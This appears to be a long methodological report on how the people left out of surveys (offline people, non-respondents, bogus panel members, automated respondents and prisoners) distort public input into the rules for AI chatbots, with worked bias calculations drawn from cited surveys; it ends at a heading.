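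Even the most popular model in the US left many people unsatisfied. It won only 45% of the time when it appeared, compared with about 25% by chance. Better sampling can therefore make a single chatbot less unfair, but some people will still prefer another.

Model rankings also varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants than it did overall, while a small Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower among Asian participants. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave very noisy rankings. The experiment also compared existing models, which differ in style and in how often they refuse requests, so it does not show how much a written constitution would change if a group were left out.

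### Training models on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific to rate replies to prompts about gender. They then trained separate versions of seven small language models on equal numbers of ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and white or Black participants.

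Models trained on women's ratings produced replies that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than replies from models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the difference between models trained on white and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. These differences are 3 to 5 percentage points, and each appeared on only one of the two qualities. Since the experiment replaced one group entirely with another, adding a missing tenth of the population would probably change a model much less.

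How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. In this experiment, switching from majority voting to keeping every rating made more than twice as much difference to toxicity as switching from men to women. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging cut it by 0.229, and majority voting cut it by 0.158. Using only replies on which all raters agreed cut it by just 0.039, partly because raters disagreed on 85% of the replies, which left less data. Lower toxicity doesn't prove that a model represents people better.

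### When a missing group makes little difference

Leaving out a group does no harm where it agrees with the rest. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if every group prefers A to B, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons also ranks A above B. This holds whatever the groups' sizes, so removing one group would not change the order.

Whether a missing group is a problem also depends on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that if raters are only supposed to apply the designers' own judgement, they don't need to resemble the public. A developer that says it is asking what the public wants can't use that defence.

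Some principles have such broad support that a missing group could hardly overturn them. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. If a missing tenth of the population rated accuracy 30 points lower, including them would lower the average by only 3 points. A missing group is more likely to change the result on whether an AI should reflect a person's own values, where opinions were much more divided, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

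People who agree on a principle may still disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone may want a chatbot to be respectful, but some may think that correcting a user's religious claim is disrespectful, while others think it is honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said they wanted and how they rated actual conversations. So a group's support for a general rule is poor evidence that the group would like the resulting chatbot.

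A vague rule also leaves more to the model's existing tendencies, which suit some people better than others. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' judgements about content moderation with those of human raters. In profiles built from three of the four datasets, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. If a developer writes its rules without hearing from these young men, the model's default judgement is likely to be a poor substitute for theirs.

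## Do people who are offline want something different?

In the UK, people who rarely go online are more likely than others to expect AI to harm them personally, but about equally hopeful about its effect on society. Differences like these would hardly change the results of a national survey in the UK, where few people are offline, but could change them a lot in a low-income country, where most people are. The direct evidence comes from one rich country and partly from very small samples, and it covers what people think of AI in general rather than how they think a chatbot should behave.

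### Who is offline in 2026

The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, do not use the internet. The table below shows how this share varies. The last column shows the result of the coverage formula for a question on which online and offline people differ by 20 percentage points.

| Population | Share offline | Error of a web survey |
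|---|---|---|
| World | 24% | 4.8 points |
| High-income countries | 7% | 1.4 points |
| Low-income countries | 68% | 13.6 points |
| Urban residents | 18% | 3.6 points |
| Rural residents | 37% | 7.4 points |
| Men | 21% | 4.2 points |
| Women | 26% | 5.2 points |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 14% | 2.8 points |
| Everyone else | 26% | 5.2 points |

The differences between men and women and between age groups are small compared with the difference between rich and poor countries. (The figure for "everyone else" includes young children, so a developer that surveys only adults would need separate figures.)

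Because the error varies so much with income, a web survey can also hide differences between countries. Suppose that 60% of online people and 40% of offline people favour some rule, in both high-income and low-income countries. A web survey would find 60% support everywhere. True support would be 58.6% in high-income countries and 46.4% in low-income ones, so the survey would wrongly show majority support in low-income countries.

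ITU estimates that 97% of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network, so at least seven in eight offline people could connect if they had a device, enough money and the necessary skills. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income per person, about three times the usual affordability target. In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95% in high-income countries. Still, more people in low-income countries own a phone than use the internet, so telephone interviewers could reach some people a web survey misses.

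Offline people in rich countries are a different group. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people and found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the past three months, but only 46% of those aged 85 and over had. About 5% of adults were offline and did not want to go online, while only 1% were offline and wanted to. The most common reasons people gave for being offline were a lack of skills (39%), a preference for doing things in person or by phone (35%) and having someone else who could do online tasks for them (31%). Only 13% mentioned cost.

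Offline people in the UK are typically old and have little wish to go online. In low-income countries, most people are offline, including many who would like to be connected. Even a very good study of British pensioners would be weak evidence of what a young farmer in Malawi wants from AI.

### Comparing web-only surveys with full samples

Pew Research Center's *Coverage Error in Internet Surveys* is the classic test of how much including offline people changes survey results. It used nine rounds of a US survey panel from 2014 and 2015. Most panel members answered online, and the rest, about 18% after weighting, usually answered on paper. Slightly fewer than half of those who didn't answer online used the internet but would not or could not take surveys there, so the test covers a broader group than people without internet access.

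The researchers calculated each result twice, once for everybody and once for the web respondents alone, and weighted both samples to match the same population figures. The remaining gaps are therefore those that ordinary weighting did not remove. Most were small:

| Gap between the two results | Number of survey items |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 114 |
| 1 point | 165 |
| 2 points | 74 |
| 3 points | 32 |
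| 4 points | 12 |
| 5 points or more | 9 |

All nine of the largest gaps concerned the internet or digital technology. For example, 82% of Americans went online every day according to the web sample, but 69% did according to the full sample. Some of the 4-point gaps were on questions that tested knowledge of news and politics, and others were on whether people had a passport or a credit card.

Even a small error in the overall result can mean that the missing people differ considerably from everyone else. If they make up 18% of the population, then by the coverage formula a 1-point error corresponds to a difference of about 6 points between the two groups, and a 5-point error to about 28 points.

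The errors were also larger within some groups, especially people aged 65 and over, who made up more than half of the paper respondents. In this age group, the share who felt very safe walking in their neighbourhood after dark was 10 points higher in the web sample, and the share interested in reading the Bible was 10 points lower. A developer that reports older people's views separately could therefore be badly wrong about them even if its national figures are accurate.

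Political opinions hardly differed between the two samples, even among older people. This is encouraging for web surveys, but Pew Research Center normally weights its panel by party affiliation as well as demographics, which may have made the political answers more similar. Many opt-in surveys about AI don't weight this way.

Later work, including the European comparison by Gaia and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The polling company Verian (2026) ran a web-only poll on AI in January 2026 and describes its sample's demographic and political make-up as "only modestly degraded" compared with a longer survey by web and telephone. But the weighted web sample in the American test also had the right make-up and still produced some wrong answers.

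It is unclear whether questions about AI belong with the nine items that went wrong. The examples given are about behaviour or ownership, such as going online every day, which offline people naturally do not do. Views on how a chatbot should behave are opinions, and offline people might well share them. But opinions about AI seem to depend on whether people use it. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, for example, non-users worried more about job loss than people who used AI at work every day. Offline people are nearly all non-users, and the groups that are least often online also use AI least. DSIT found that 59% of UK adults had used generative AI in the past three months, but only 8% of those aged 85 and over.

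Leaving out offline people is probably riskiest for questions whose answers depend on experience with technology, such as whether people should always be able to talk to a human instead of an AI. It may matter less for questions about whether a chatbot should take sides in politics, since it made little difference to the political items. Religious questions seem riskier than political ones, given the gap in Bible reading among older Americans.

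### What UK surveys have found about AI

The UK government has run a regular survey on data and AI since 2021. The fourth round, DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), surveyed 4,947 people online and another 200 people with very low digital engagement by telephone. To qualify for the telephone interviews, for at least three of five statements, such as "I don't tend to use email" and "I find using online devices such as smartphones difficult", people had to either agree or say that they did not do the activity at all.

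| Opinion | Telephone sample | Online sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on me | 51% | 29% |
| AI will have a positive impact on me | 17% | 39% |
| AI will have a negative impact on society | 34% | 33% |
| AI will have a positive impact on society | 43% | 43% |
| Collecting and analysing data is good for society | 56% | 44% |
| I trust the government to act in my best interest | 22% | 38% |
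| I trust academic researchers to act in my best interest | 42% | 76% |

The telephone respondents were more likely than the online sample to think that data collection is good for society, and equally likely to expect society to benefit from AI, but they did not expect to share in the benefits. Their doubt seems reasonable for people who find smartphones difficult, since an AI system that saves time for others may replace a clerk they used to talk to. Lower trust in institutions may also play a part, though the survey did not test either explanation.

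How much these people would change a national result depends partly on how many of them there are. *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025), from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses almost the same five statements and puts the group at about 7% of the population. If 51% of this group and 29% of everyone else expect AI to harm them, the national figure is 30.5%. Leaving the group out would lower it by only 1.5 points, even though the group differs from everyone else by 22 points.

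*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, drew 3,513 people from a panel whose members had been chosen at random. It deliberately included extra people from groups that surveys often miss, so the sample had 962 people with low digital skills and 1,319 on low incomes. Respondents counted as having low digital skills if they could not do any of the tasks in at least one of five areas, such as communicating or solving problems.

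Only 41% of people with low digital skills thought that large language models such as ChatGPT were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. They were also less likely to be concerned about these models (38% compared with 47%) and about mental health chatbots. This is probably because many of them had no firm opinion about these systems. They had more of an opinion about AI making decisions that affect their lives, with 69% uncomfortable about it, compared with 63% of the public.

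The Ada Lovelace Institute also examined whether income matters in its own right. For each technology, the researchers scored people by subtracting their level of concern from the level of benefit they saw. People on low incomes had lower scores than others for most of the technologies, even when the researchers held constant age, sex, education, ethnicity, digital skills and some attitudes to technology. Since offline people are often poor, some of the apparent effect of being offline may be an effect of poverty. A developer who recruited only well-off offline people would then miss part of the difference.

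### Small samples, telephone interviews and missing countries

Only 77 people in the telephone sample answered the questions about AI's impact, although 85% of the sample had heard of AI. This makes the margin of error about 11 points, even before allowing for weighting. The gap in expected personal harm is too large to be due to chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 points. Both groups came out at 43% on the question about society, but their true figures could differ by 10 points in either direction.

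The two groups' answers may also differ because one group spoke to an interviewer while the other filled in a form on a screen. People may give more polite answers to a human, or forget the first options by the time they have heard the last. For this reason, DSIT advises caution when comparing the two samples.

Sometimes the questions differ as well. In the telephone sample, 93% saw the sale of data for profit as a risk, compared with a little over half of the online sample. But online respondents had to choose the three greatest risks from a list, whereas telephone respondents seem to have judged each risk separately. Someone who saw every item as a risk could report all of them by telephone but only three online, so the gap is weak evidence of how the groups differ.

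Researchers can separate the effect of being interviewed from the effect of being offline by interviewing some online people by telephone too. Pew Research Center did this in one of its nine rounds. It randomly assigned web members to answer online or by telephone, and telephoned everyone who usually answered on paper. This let it compare people who differed in internet use but had all answered by telephone. The UK government could make the same comparison for views on AI by telephoning a few hundred members of its online sample.

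The UK samples also contain many people who use the internet. Someone who prefers to shop in person, avoids online banking and gets help from a grandchild with the internet would qualify for the government's telephone interviews even if they went online every week. In the ICO survey, 68% of this group said they depended on others for help using the internet.

This problem is greater in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey. Of its 962 respondents with low digital skills, about 144 answered by telephone (65% of the 222 telephone interviews), so roughly 820 must have answered online. The results therefore mostly describe people who are online but struggle with it. The comparison with the public is cleaner because nearly everyone answered online, but people who never go online may differ more from the public. The researchers think people with fewer digital skills are probably still underrepresented,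 because the panel held little information for finding them.

A larger comparison should already be possible. About 3,600 people filled in the 2025/26 DSIT survey on paper, and the paper form included the questions about AI's risks and benefits. The survey's chapter on AI breaks down answers to these questions by age but not by whether people responded on paper or online. Separate figures would show whether the pattern among the 77 telephone respondents holds in this larger group, although some people who choose paper do use the internet.

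None of these surveys took place in a low-income country. In the UK, a difference of 22 points between the digitally disengaged and everyone else changes the national result by 1.5 points. In a country where 68% of people are offline, a difference of just over 2 points would have the same effect. Offline people's views therefore affect global survey results most in low-income countries.

### Opinions formed during the interview

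People who have never used a chatbot may have no opinion about how one should behave until an interviewer asks them. If so, including them in a survey could add noise rather than views that were missing.

There are some signs of this in the UK data. In the 2023 round of the government survey, the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the share of telephone respondents who expected AI to have a negative impact on society was 38%, up from 3% a year earlier. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a jump, even in a small sample. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so people may really have changed their minds. But opinions that move this far in a year were probably not very firm to begin with. (The 2024 figure of 34% is not directly comparable, because the government changed which scores count as negative.)

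When DSIT asked about the benefits of AI for society, "don't know" was the most common answer among people aged 85 and over, at 37%. Only 9% of this age group said they had known a lot or a fair amount about AI before the survey.

The same people had clearer views on other questions. Three quarters of those aged 85 and over were concerned about harmful content made with AI, not far below the 88% of all adults. They may struggle to list the benefits of a tool they have never used, but they understand being deceived by a fake picture. Someone who has never used a chatbot can also have a firm view on whether an adviser should admit to being unsure, or whether a computer should decide who gets welfare payments.

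People can also be affected by AI without using it. AI systems that assess eligibility for welfare benefits can affect people who never go online, but only 18% of the UK public had heard of these systems, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. If developers excluded everyone without well-informed opinions, they would also have to exclude many internet users. In the 2024 DSIT survey, 71% of the online sample knew little or nothing about how data is used to train AI. Converse's 1964 finding about unconsidered opinions also came from a study of ordinary political views, not from people who lacked a particular technology.

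It seems better to measure how firm offline people's opinions are than to assume they have none. Researchers could ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later, or word a question in two ways and see whether the answers change. They should also test online people, because unstable answers are a reason to leave out offline people only if online people's answers are more stable.

Researchers also need to decide what to do with people who have no opinion. Group-aware consensus counts a pass the same as a disagreement. Suppose 54% of offline participants agree with a statement, 40% pass because they don't understand it, and only 6% disagree. If the software treated offline participants as a separate opinion group, their passes could keep the statement out of the constitution.

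An interviewer can reduce the number of passes by giving people something concrete to judge. For example, the interviewer could read out two replies to a question about a medicine and ask which is better, instead of asking whether an AI should "respect autonomy". People can compare two pieces of advice without knowing what a language model is.

Showing offline people how a chatbot works may change their opinions. A developer that wants to describe current public opinion should therefore ask before explaining anything, and accept "don't know" as an answer. One that wants rules people would still support after seeing how a chatbot works should ask afterwards. Asking both before and after takes longer, but it would show how much of the difference between online and offline people comes from unfamiliarity with AI.

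## Who is invited but does not answer?

Most people invited to an online survey do not complete it, even if they signed up to receive such invitations. Tourangeau, Groves and colleagues, in *The Presentation of a Web Survey, Nonresponse and Measurement Error* (2009), invited 47,078 members of two opt-in panels to a survey about "attitudes and lifestyles". The survey was completed by 4.1% of those invited from one panel and 14.8% from the other. The resulting nonresponse error can distort a survey even if its sampling frame covers the whole population, including offline people.

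### From the invitation to the last question

Researchers can lose an invited person at several points. She may never see the invitation because she has moved or it went to spam. She may read it and refuse, or start the survey and break off. *Dropouts on the Web* describes breaking off as the result of a shift in motives, in which payment or interest in the topic keeps people going at first, but fatigue and boredom grow stronger with every page. PRISM's task took 70 minutes, which is long enough for people to get bored.

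In a study with several rounds, some people who finish the first will not come back. Gummer, Bartholomäus and Weiß (2026), in *Respondents' Preferred Survey Topics*, cite evidence that people interested in politics are less likely to drop out of political panels. The Collective Intelligence Project plans to question the same people about AI repeatedly, so its later rounds may over-represent people interested in AI. Its researchers could at least check for this, because they will have first-round answers from everyone who leaves.

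A high response rate may measure only the last step in recruiting respondents. In April 2026, 5,103 of the 5,898 panel members Pew Research Center selected for a survey completed it, according to its methodology note. That is 87%, but the figure does not count people who had declined to join the panel.

### The nonresponse formula

Some people who receive an invitation are more likely to answer than others. The bias in an average depends on how closely people's chance of responding is related to what they would say:

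nonresponse bias = Cov(chance of responding, answer) / average chance of responding

The covariance, Cov, is positive if people who would give higher answers are more likely to respond, and zero if the two are unrelated.

Suppose 30% of a population follows news about AI and 70% does not. A certain rule for chatbots has the support of 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, so true support is 46%. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second respond, the average chance of responding is 9.5%. The covariance is the average of chance times answer, minus the product of the two averages:

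(0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.4) − 0.095 × 0.46 = 0.0063

Dividing by 0.095 gives a bias of 6.6 percentage points, so the survey would wrongly show a majority, with 52.6% support. The table shows what happens if the researchers try harder to get answers.

| Response among people who follow AI news | Response among others | Overall response rate | Support in the survey | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
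| 20% | 5% | 9.5% | 52.6% | 6.6 points |
| 40% | 10% | 19% | 52.6% | 6.6 points |
| 40% | 5% | 15.5% | 55.5% | 9.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 46% | None |

Nonresponse bias disappears only when people who are keen to respond and people who are not respond at the same rate. Doubling everyone's chance of responding leaves the bias unchanged, and persuading more of the keen people to respond increases it.

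Response rates and bias are also weakly linked in real surveys. The survey methodologist Robert Groves argued in 2006 that a higher response rate does not automatically reduce bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) reports that two years later, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias and found very little correlation between its size and the nonresponse rate. The book also describes a Belgian health survey with a 61% response rate, whose estimate of poor health was 19% lower than the census figure. By contrast, when Pew Research Center compared a survey with a 25% response rate to a more thorough one that reached 50%, 77 of 84 results were statistically indistinguishable.

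The size of the bias therefore depends on the question. Questions about volunteering are a well-known example, because people who do unpaid work for their community are also more willing to answer surveys. *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* (Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) found that nine online samples overestimated, by an average of 20 percentage points, the share of Americans who had worked with neighbours to fix a local problem. The National Research Council notes that volunteers are over-represented even within demographic groups, so ordinary weighting cannot remove this bias.

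Writing rules for a chatbot is a kind of civic work, so it probably attracts civic-minded people. They might be keener than others on rules that put the common good first. However, when Kennedy and colleagues reweighted Pew Research Center's panel to correct its surplus of civic-minded people, estimates of party identification, ideology and news consumption hardly changed. Such a surplus may not matter much for most questions about AI either.

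### Interest in the topic

People may also answer because the subject interests them. Groves, Presser and Dipko tested this in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004), an experiment with five survey topics and samples from five populations with known links to those topics. They also varied the payment because they expected money to bring in people who did not care about the subject. According to a summary by Gummer and colleagues, people were more likely to take part if they found the topic interesting.

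A later experiment by Groves and other colleagues, which Tourangeau and colleagues describe, shows how this can distort the answers. The researchers mailed questionnaires to members of a birdwatching association, donors to the World Wildlife Fund and members of the general public. They presented some as a survey about birds and others as a survey about shopping mall design. The birdwatchers responded much more often than the other two groups when the topic was birds. Among the wildlife donors who responded, those who got the bird version were much more likely to say they had been birdwatching in the past year. A $2 payment weakened this link.

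Part of the difference may come from memory, because the bird version had a large picture of a bird on its cover, which could have reminded people of trips they would otherwise have forgotten. The effect is also hard to reproduce. Groves and colleagues varied the topic in several experiments, and only this one found a significant effect. Tourangeau and colleagues invited the 3,000 people who had completed their first survey to a second one, telling some it was about gun control and others it was about crime prevention. The stated topic made little difference to who answered. But these people had joined a panel and had just completed a survey, so they may have been willing to answer questions about almost anything.

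An invitation to a survey about AI probably appeals most to enthusiasts and to people who are alarmed by AI. If each of these groups made up 15% of the population and responded at a rate of 20%, while the indifferent 70% responded at a rate of 5%, the two groups would make up 63% of respondents instead of 30%. The average level of worry might still be about right, because their opposing views would offset each other, but the public would look far more divided than it is. Under group-aware consensus, enthusiasts and alarmed people could form the two opinion groups, and either could block a rule that most people would accept.

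If enthusiasts are the more eager of the two groups to answer, the average will be wrong too. Such eagerness would fit the optimism that OpenAI's grant teams noticed among people recruited online, though that optimism may only reflect who joins online platforms. Developers could cheaply test whether interest in AI affects who answers by inviting a random half of a sample to a survey about AI and the other half to one about "technology and daily life". Gummer and colleagues cite an experiment in which leaving the political topic out of the invitation raised the response rate.

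### Distrust of whoever is asking

People who distrust AI companies have good reason to ignore their surveys, since they may suspect that the company will misuse their answers or has already decided what to do. Even a modest difference in willingness to answer would distort the results. If 15% of people trust AI companies and are twice as likely as everyone else to answer, the survey would find 26% trust. Answers to questions that correlate with trust, such as whether companies should be free to release new models, would be biased in the same direction.

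There is little direct evidence on whether distrustful people avoid answering AI surveys. Few respondents to Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, so many distrustful people did answer. People do not trust surveys much more than they trust AI companies. Verasight's *Fewer than a third of Americans trust public polling* reports that, in a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults, 29% trusted public polls and 33% distrusted them. In the same poll, 81% said they would probably help researchers collect or analyse data. But all the respondents belonged to Verasight's own panel, and people who never join panels are likely to be less willing to help.

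Older studies found that people are more likely to answer surveys from government agencies than from other sponsors. This may not hold for people who fear the government, such as refugees waiting for an asylum decision. It also seems doubtful for digitally disengaged people in Britain, who are less likely than others to trust the government.

A sponsor's name can also change what people say. The invitation to the second survey by Tourangeau and colleagues named one of three invented sponsors. The name had little effect on who took part, but people who thought they were answering a coalition of gun owners supported gun control less than they had a month earlier. Tourangeau and colleagues argue that respondents use the sponsor's name to guess what kind of answer would be useful. Someone who thinks a chatbot's developer is asking may therefore criticise the chatbot less. A developer can reduce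 this risk by having an independent organisation run the survey, but the developer should still tell participants how it will use their answers.

### Invitations to citizens' assemblies

Some organisers who want considered opinions hold citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people meet for several days to hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. The organisers usually send invitations to randomly chosen households, but the great majority of recipients do not volunteer. People with inflexible jobs, small children or little confidence in speaking to a group have more reason to decline an assembly than a ten-minute survey.

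The organisers then draw the panel from the volunteers, using quotas to make it resemble the population. Suppose they invite 5,000 graduates and 5,000 people without a degree, and 150 of the graduates (3%) and 50 of the others (1%) volunteer. If the panel needs 20 of each, a graduate who volunteers has a 13% chance of getting in and a non-graduate has a 40% chance. The quotas make up for the difference in willingness between the two groups, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen.

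When a panel must meet quotas for age, sex, region and education at once, volunteers' chances of a place can become extremely unequal. A volunteer with a rare combination of traits may be almost certain of a place, while someone with a common combination has hardly any chance. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) designed lotteries that meet the quotas while keeping the chances as equal as possible. One of their algorithms assigns probabilities to panels that meet every quota. It sets these probabilities so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of a place gets the highest chance possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. The organisers then draw one panel at random using these probabilities.

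This makes the lottery fairer to volunteers, but it can't do anything for people who declined. If the only non-graduates who volunteer are fascinated by AI, every possible panel will contain 20 of them. Organisers could ask volunteers how worried they are about AI and add a quota for worry. But to set that quota they would need to know how worried the public is, and that figure has to come from a survey that has its own nonresponse.

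### False answers from paid panels

Payment can bring in people who have no interest in AI, but it also attracts people who only want the money. These people, whom survey researchers call bogus respondents, answer without regard to the truth and try to finish as many surveys as they can. They are mainly a problem for opt-in panels, because they have few ways to join panels recruited offline by random sampling.

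Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* (2024) shows how large the resulting errors can be. In one opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. The true share is practically zero. In another opt-in poll, which made headlines in December 2023, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked the same question of its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

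Many of the bogus respondents in these figures are probably neither young nor Hispanic. Pew Research Center suspects that people claim these identities to qualify for more surveys, because researchers are often short of young and Hispanic participants. The figures therefore do not mean that young or Hispanic people answer carelessly.

False claims of membership distort results most for small groups. Suppose refugees make up 1% of a population, so that a survey of 1,000 people includes 10, and another 10 respondents falsely say they are refugees. If 20% of the real refugees support a rule and the impostors say yes to everything, measured support among "refugees" is 60%. The national result moves by less than one point, so nobody would notice the error there. A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of impostors grows with it. Quotas can increase the error, since an impostor who fills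 a place may cause the survey to turn a real member away.

Fraudulent responses can affect well-known panels too. In 2025, the Bible Society published a report, based on YouGov polling, in which church attendance among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales had apparently jumped from 4% to 16% in six years, according to Emma Fowle in *Premier Christianity*. The society withdrew the report after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its 2024 data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. The episode is a reason to check carefully the figures for young respondents in Anthropic's Public Record survey, which also used YouGov. It is not evidence that the survey's results are wrong, because the survey was done in another country and a later year.

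Bogus respondents are hard to remove. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared three methods on a sample of 11,114 US adults. Trap questions, such as whether people had ever visited the International Space Station, worked fairly well. They flagged 18% of the sample, and removing those respondents cut the share who gave an implausible number of "yes" answers from 7% to 1%. A commercial screening service cut it to 2% but flagged nearly half of the sample, most often because of a problem with a written answer. In a survey that asks people to write their own rules for chatbots, a filter like that might also remove genuine participants who find writing difficult.

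The third method, matching people's names and addresses to voter records, made the data worse. It raised the share of implausible yes-sayers to 12%, because it excluded everyone who would not give these details, and only 3% of those people were yes-sayers. Identity checks of this kind could easily remove cautious refugees or critics of AI companies while letting many impostors through.

### Automated respondents

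Language models can now complete surveys too. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that in 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent whose answers were indistinguishable from a human's. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* concludes that such agents can pass nearly all the usual quality checks. They can also give whatever age, ethnicity or background a quota requires.

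Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a believable account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They say nobody has shown that agents can keep up such accounts on a large scale. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer. A 2026 study that Prolific funded found probable machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The risk seems to depend heavily on the supplier, so a developer that buys a sample should ask how the company verifies its members.

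Real people may also ask a chatbot to write their answers for them. In paid online tasks that involve a lot of writing, reported use of language models approaches one third. This lowers the quality of most surveys, but in value elicitation it is also circular, because the developer may train its next model on an existing model's opinions while believing that they came from the public.

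## What would it take to ask people in prison?

People in prison rarely receive survey invitations. But when the US government invited a random sample of prisoners to an interview in 2016, 70% took part, a far higher share than in most online surveys. None of the AI exercises compared earlier recruited in prisons, so nobody can tell from their results what prisoners want from AI.

### Why ordinary surveys miss prisoners

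Most official surveys draw their samples from households, so they leave out people in prison. *Invisible Men* (Pettit, 2012) lists 13 major US government surveys. Ten of them sample only households, including the one that measures how many people become victims of crime.

AI value elicitation mostly happens online, where people in US prisons can't take part. They can't use the internet or receive phone calls, as The Marshall Project, a criminal justice news organisation, explains in *How We Pulled Off A Groundbreaking Political Survey Behind Bars* (2020). Anyone who wants to question them needs permission from the authorities, who also decide which prisoners an interviewer may meet.

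Pettit points out that former prisoners move often and have high rates of homelessness, so household surveys are likely to miss many of them too.

*Prison Matters 2025* (UN Office on Drugs and Crime, 2025) estimates that 11.7 million people were in prison at the end of 2023. The exact number is uncertain. *World Prison Population List (14th edition)* (Fair and Walmsley, 2024) gives a total of 10.99 million from published figures, or more than 11.5 million including estimates for detention centres in China and prison camps in North Korea.

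US prisons hold people serving longer sentences, while local jails mostly hold people awaiting trial. The US figures below come from *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025), *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) and *Mass Incarceration* (Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner, 2026).

| Population | Number | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners worldwide, end of 2023 | 11.7 million | Almost 94% men; 3.7 million without a sentence |
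| US state and federal prisons, end of 2023 | 1,254,200 | 93% men; among those with sentences of over a year, 33% Black, 31% white and 23% Hispanic |
| US local jails, mid-2024 | 658,700 | Mostly people awaiting trial |
| All US places of confinement, 2026 | Nearly 2 million | Also includes youth facilities, immigration detention and some psychiatric hospitals |

Jails are harder to sample than prisons because people pass through them quickly. Zeng reports 7.9 million admissions in a year and an average daily population of 667,700, which implies an average stay of about a month. If researchers drew names from a jail's list in March and arrived in May, many of those people would have left.

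### How missing prisoners distort figures on Black men

Prisoners are too few to change most national results. About 145 in every 100,000 people worldwide are in prison. Even if their answers to a question differed from everyone else's by 50 percentage points, leaving them out would shift the average by less than 0.1 points under the coverage formula.

In some groups, though, a large share of people are in prison. By Pettit's estimate, 37% of Black American men aged 20 to 34 without a high school diploma were in prison or jail in 2008, compared with 12% of white men of the same age and education. Pettit recalculated several official statistics to include inmates. The table shows results for men aged 20 to 34 in 2008. The dropout rate comes from Pettit's summary of the book.

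| Statistic | Household survey | With inmates included |
|---|---|---|
| High school dropout rate, Black men | 13.5% | 19% |
| Gap in dropout rates between Black and white men | 6.3 points | About 11 points |
| Voter turnout, Black men | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Voter turnout, white men | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Voter turnout, Black men without a diploma | 33.5% | 20.4% |
| Voter turnout, white men without a diploma | 16.5% | 14.4% |

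According to the household survey, young Black men were more likely to vote than young white men, but including inmates reverses the order. The coverage formula accounts for most of the change among Black men without a diploma. If nobody in prison or jail votes, leaving out 37.2% of the group inflates its turnout by 0.372 × 33.5 = 12.5 points, close to the 13.1 points in the table.

Leaving prisoners out of a survey can also create a false trend. In a passage from *Invisible Men* quoted by Healy (2013), Pettit explains that the racial gap in high school completion seemed to narrow from 13.6 points in 1980 to 6.3 points in 2008. With inmates included, the gap had stayed near 11 points for most of the previous 20 years. Part of the apparent progress arose because more of the men who had dropped out were in prison, where the survey did not count them.

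These estimates are very uncertain. Depending on the data source, between 30% and 52% of young Black men without a diploma were in prison or jail. The distortion is probably smaller today, since the US prison population fell by about 20% between 2013 and 2023. Pettit could make the correction only because the government had asked inmates about their education in interviews.

Surveys about AI could go wrong in the same way on questions about policing, surveillance and automated risk scores, which courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Suppose 60% of young Black men without a diploma outside prison support such scores, but only 30% of those inside do. A household survey would find 60% support in this group, but at the 2008 incarceration rate, true support would be 49%. Among all Black men aged 20 to 34, of whom 11.4% were in prison or jail, the same gap in support would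 produce an error of about 3 points.

Prisoners don't necessarily oppose these tools, however. Someone who thinks a judge treated them unfairly might prefer a computer, while someone who thinks a score kept them in prison might want such scores banned. Prisoners may also have distinctive views on ordinary chatbots, including how much legal help they should give and whether they should report illegal activity, as members of the public proposed in Collective Constitutional AI.

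### The US Survey of Prison Inmates

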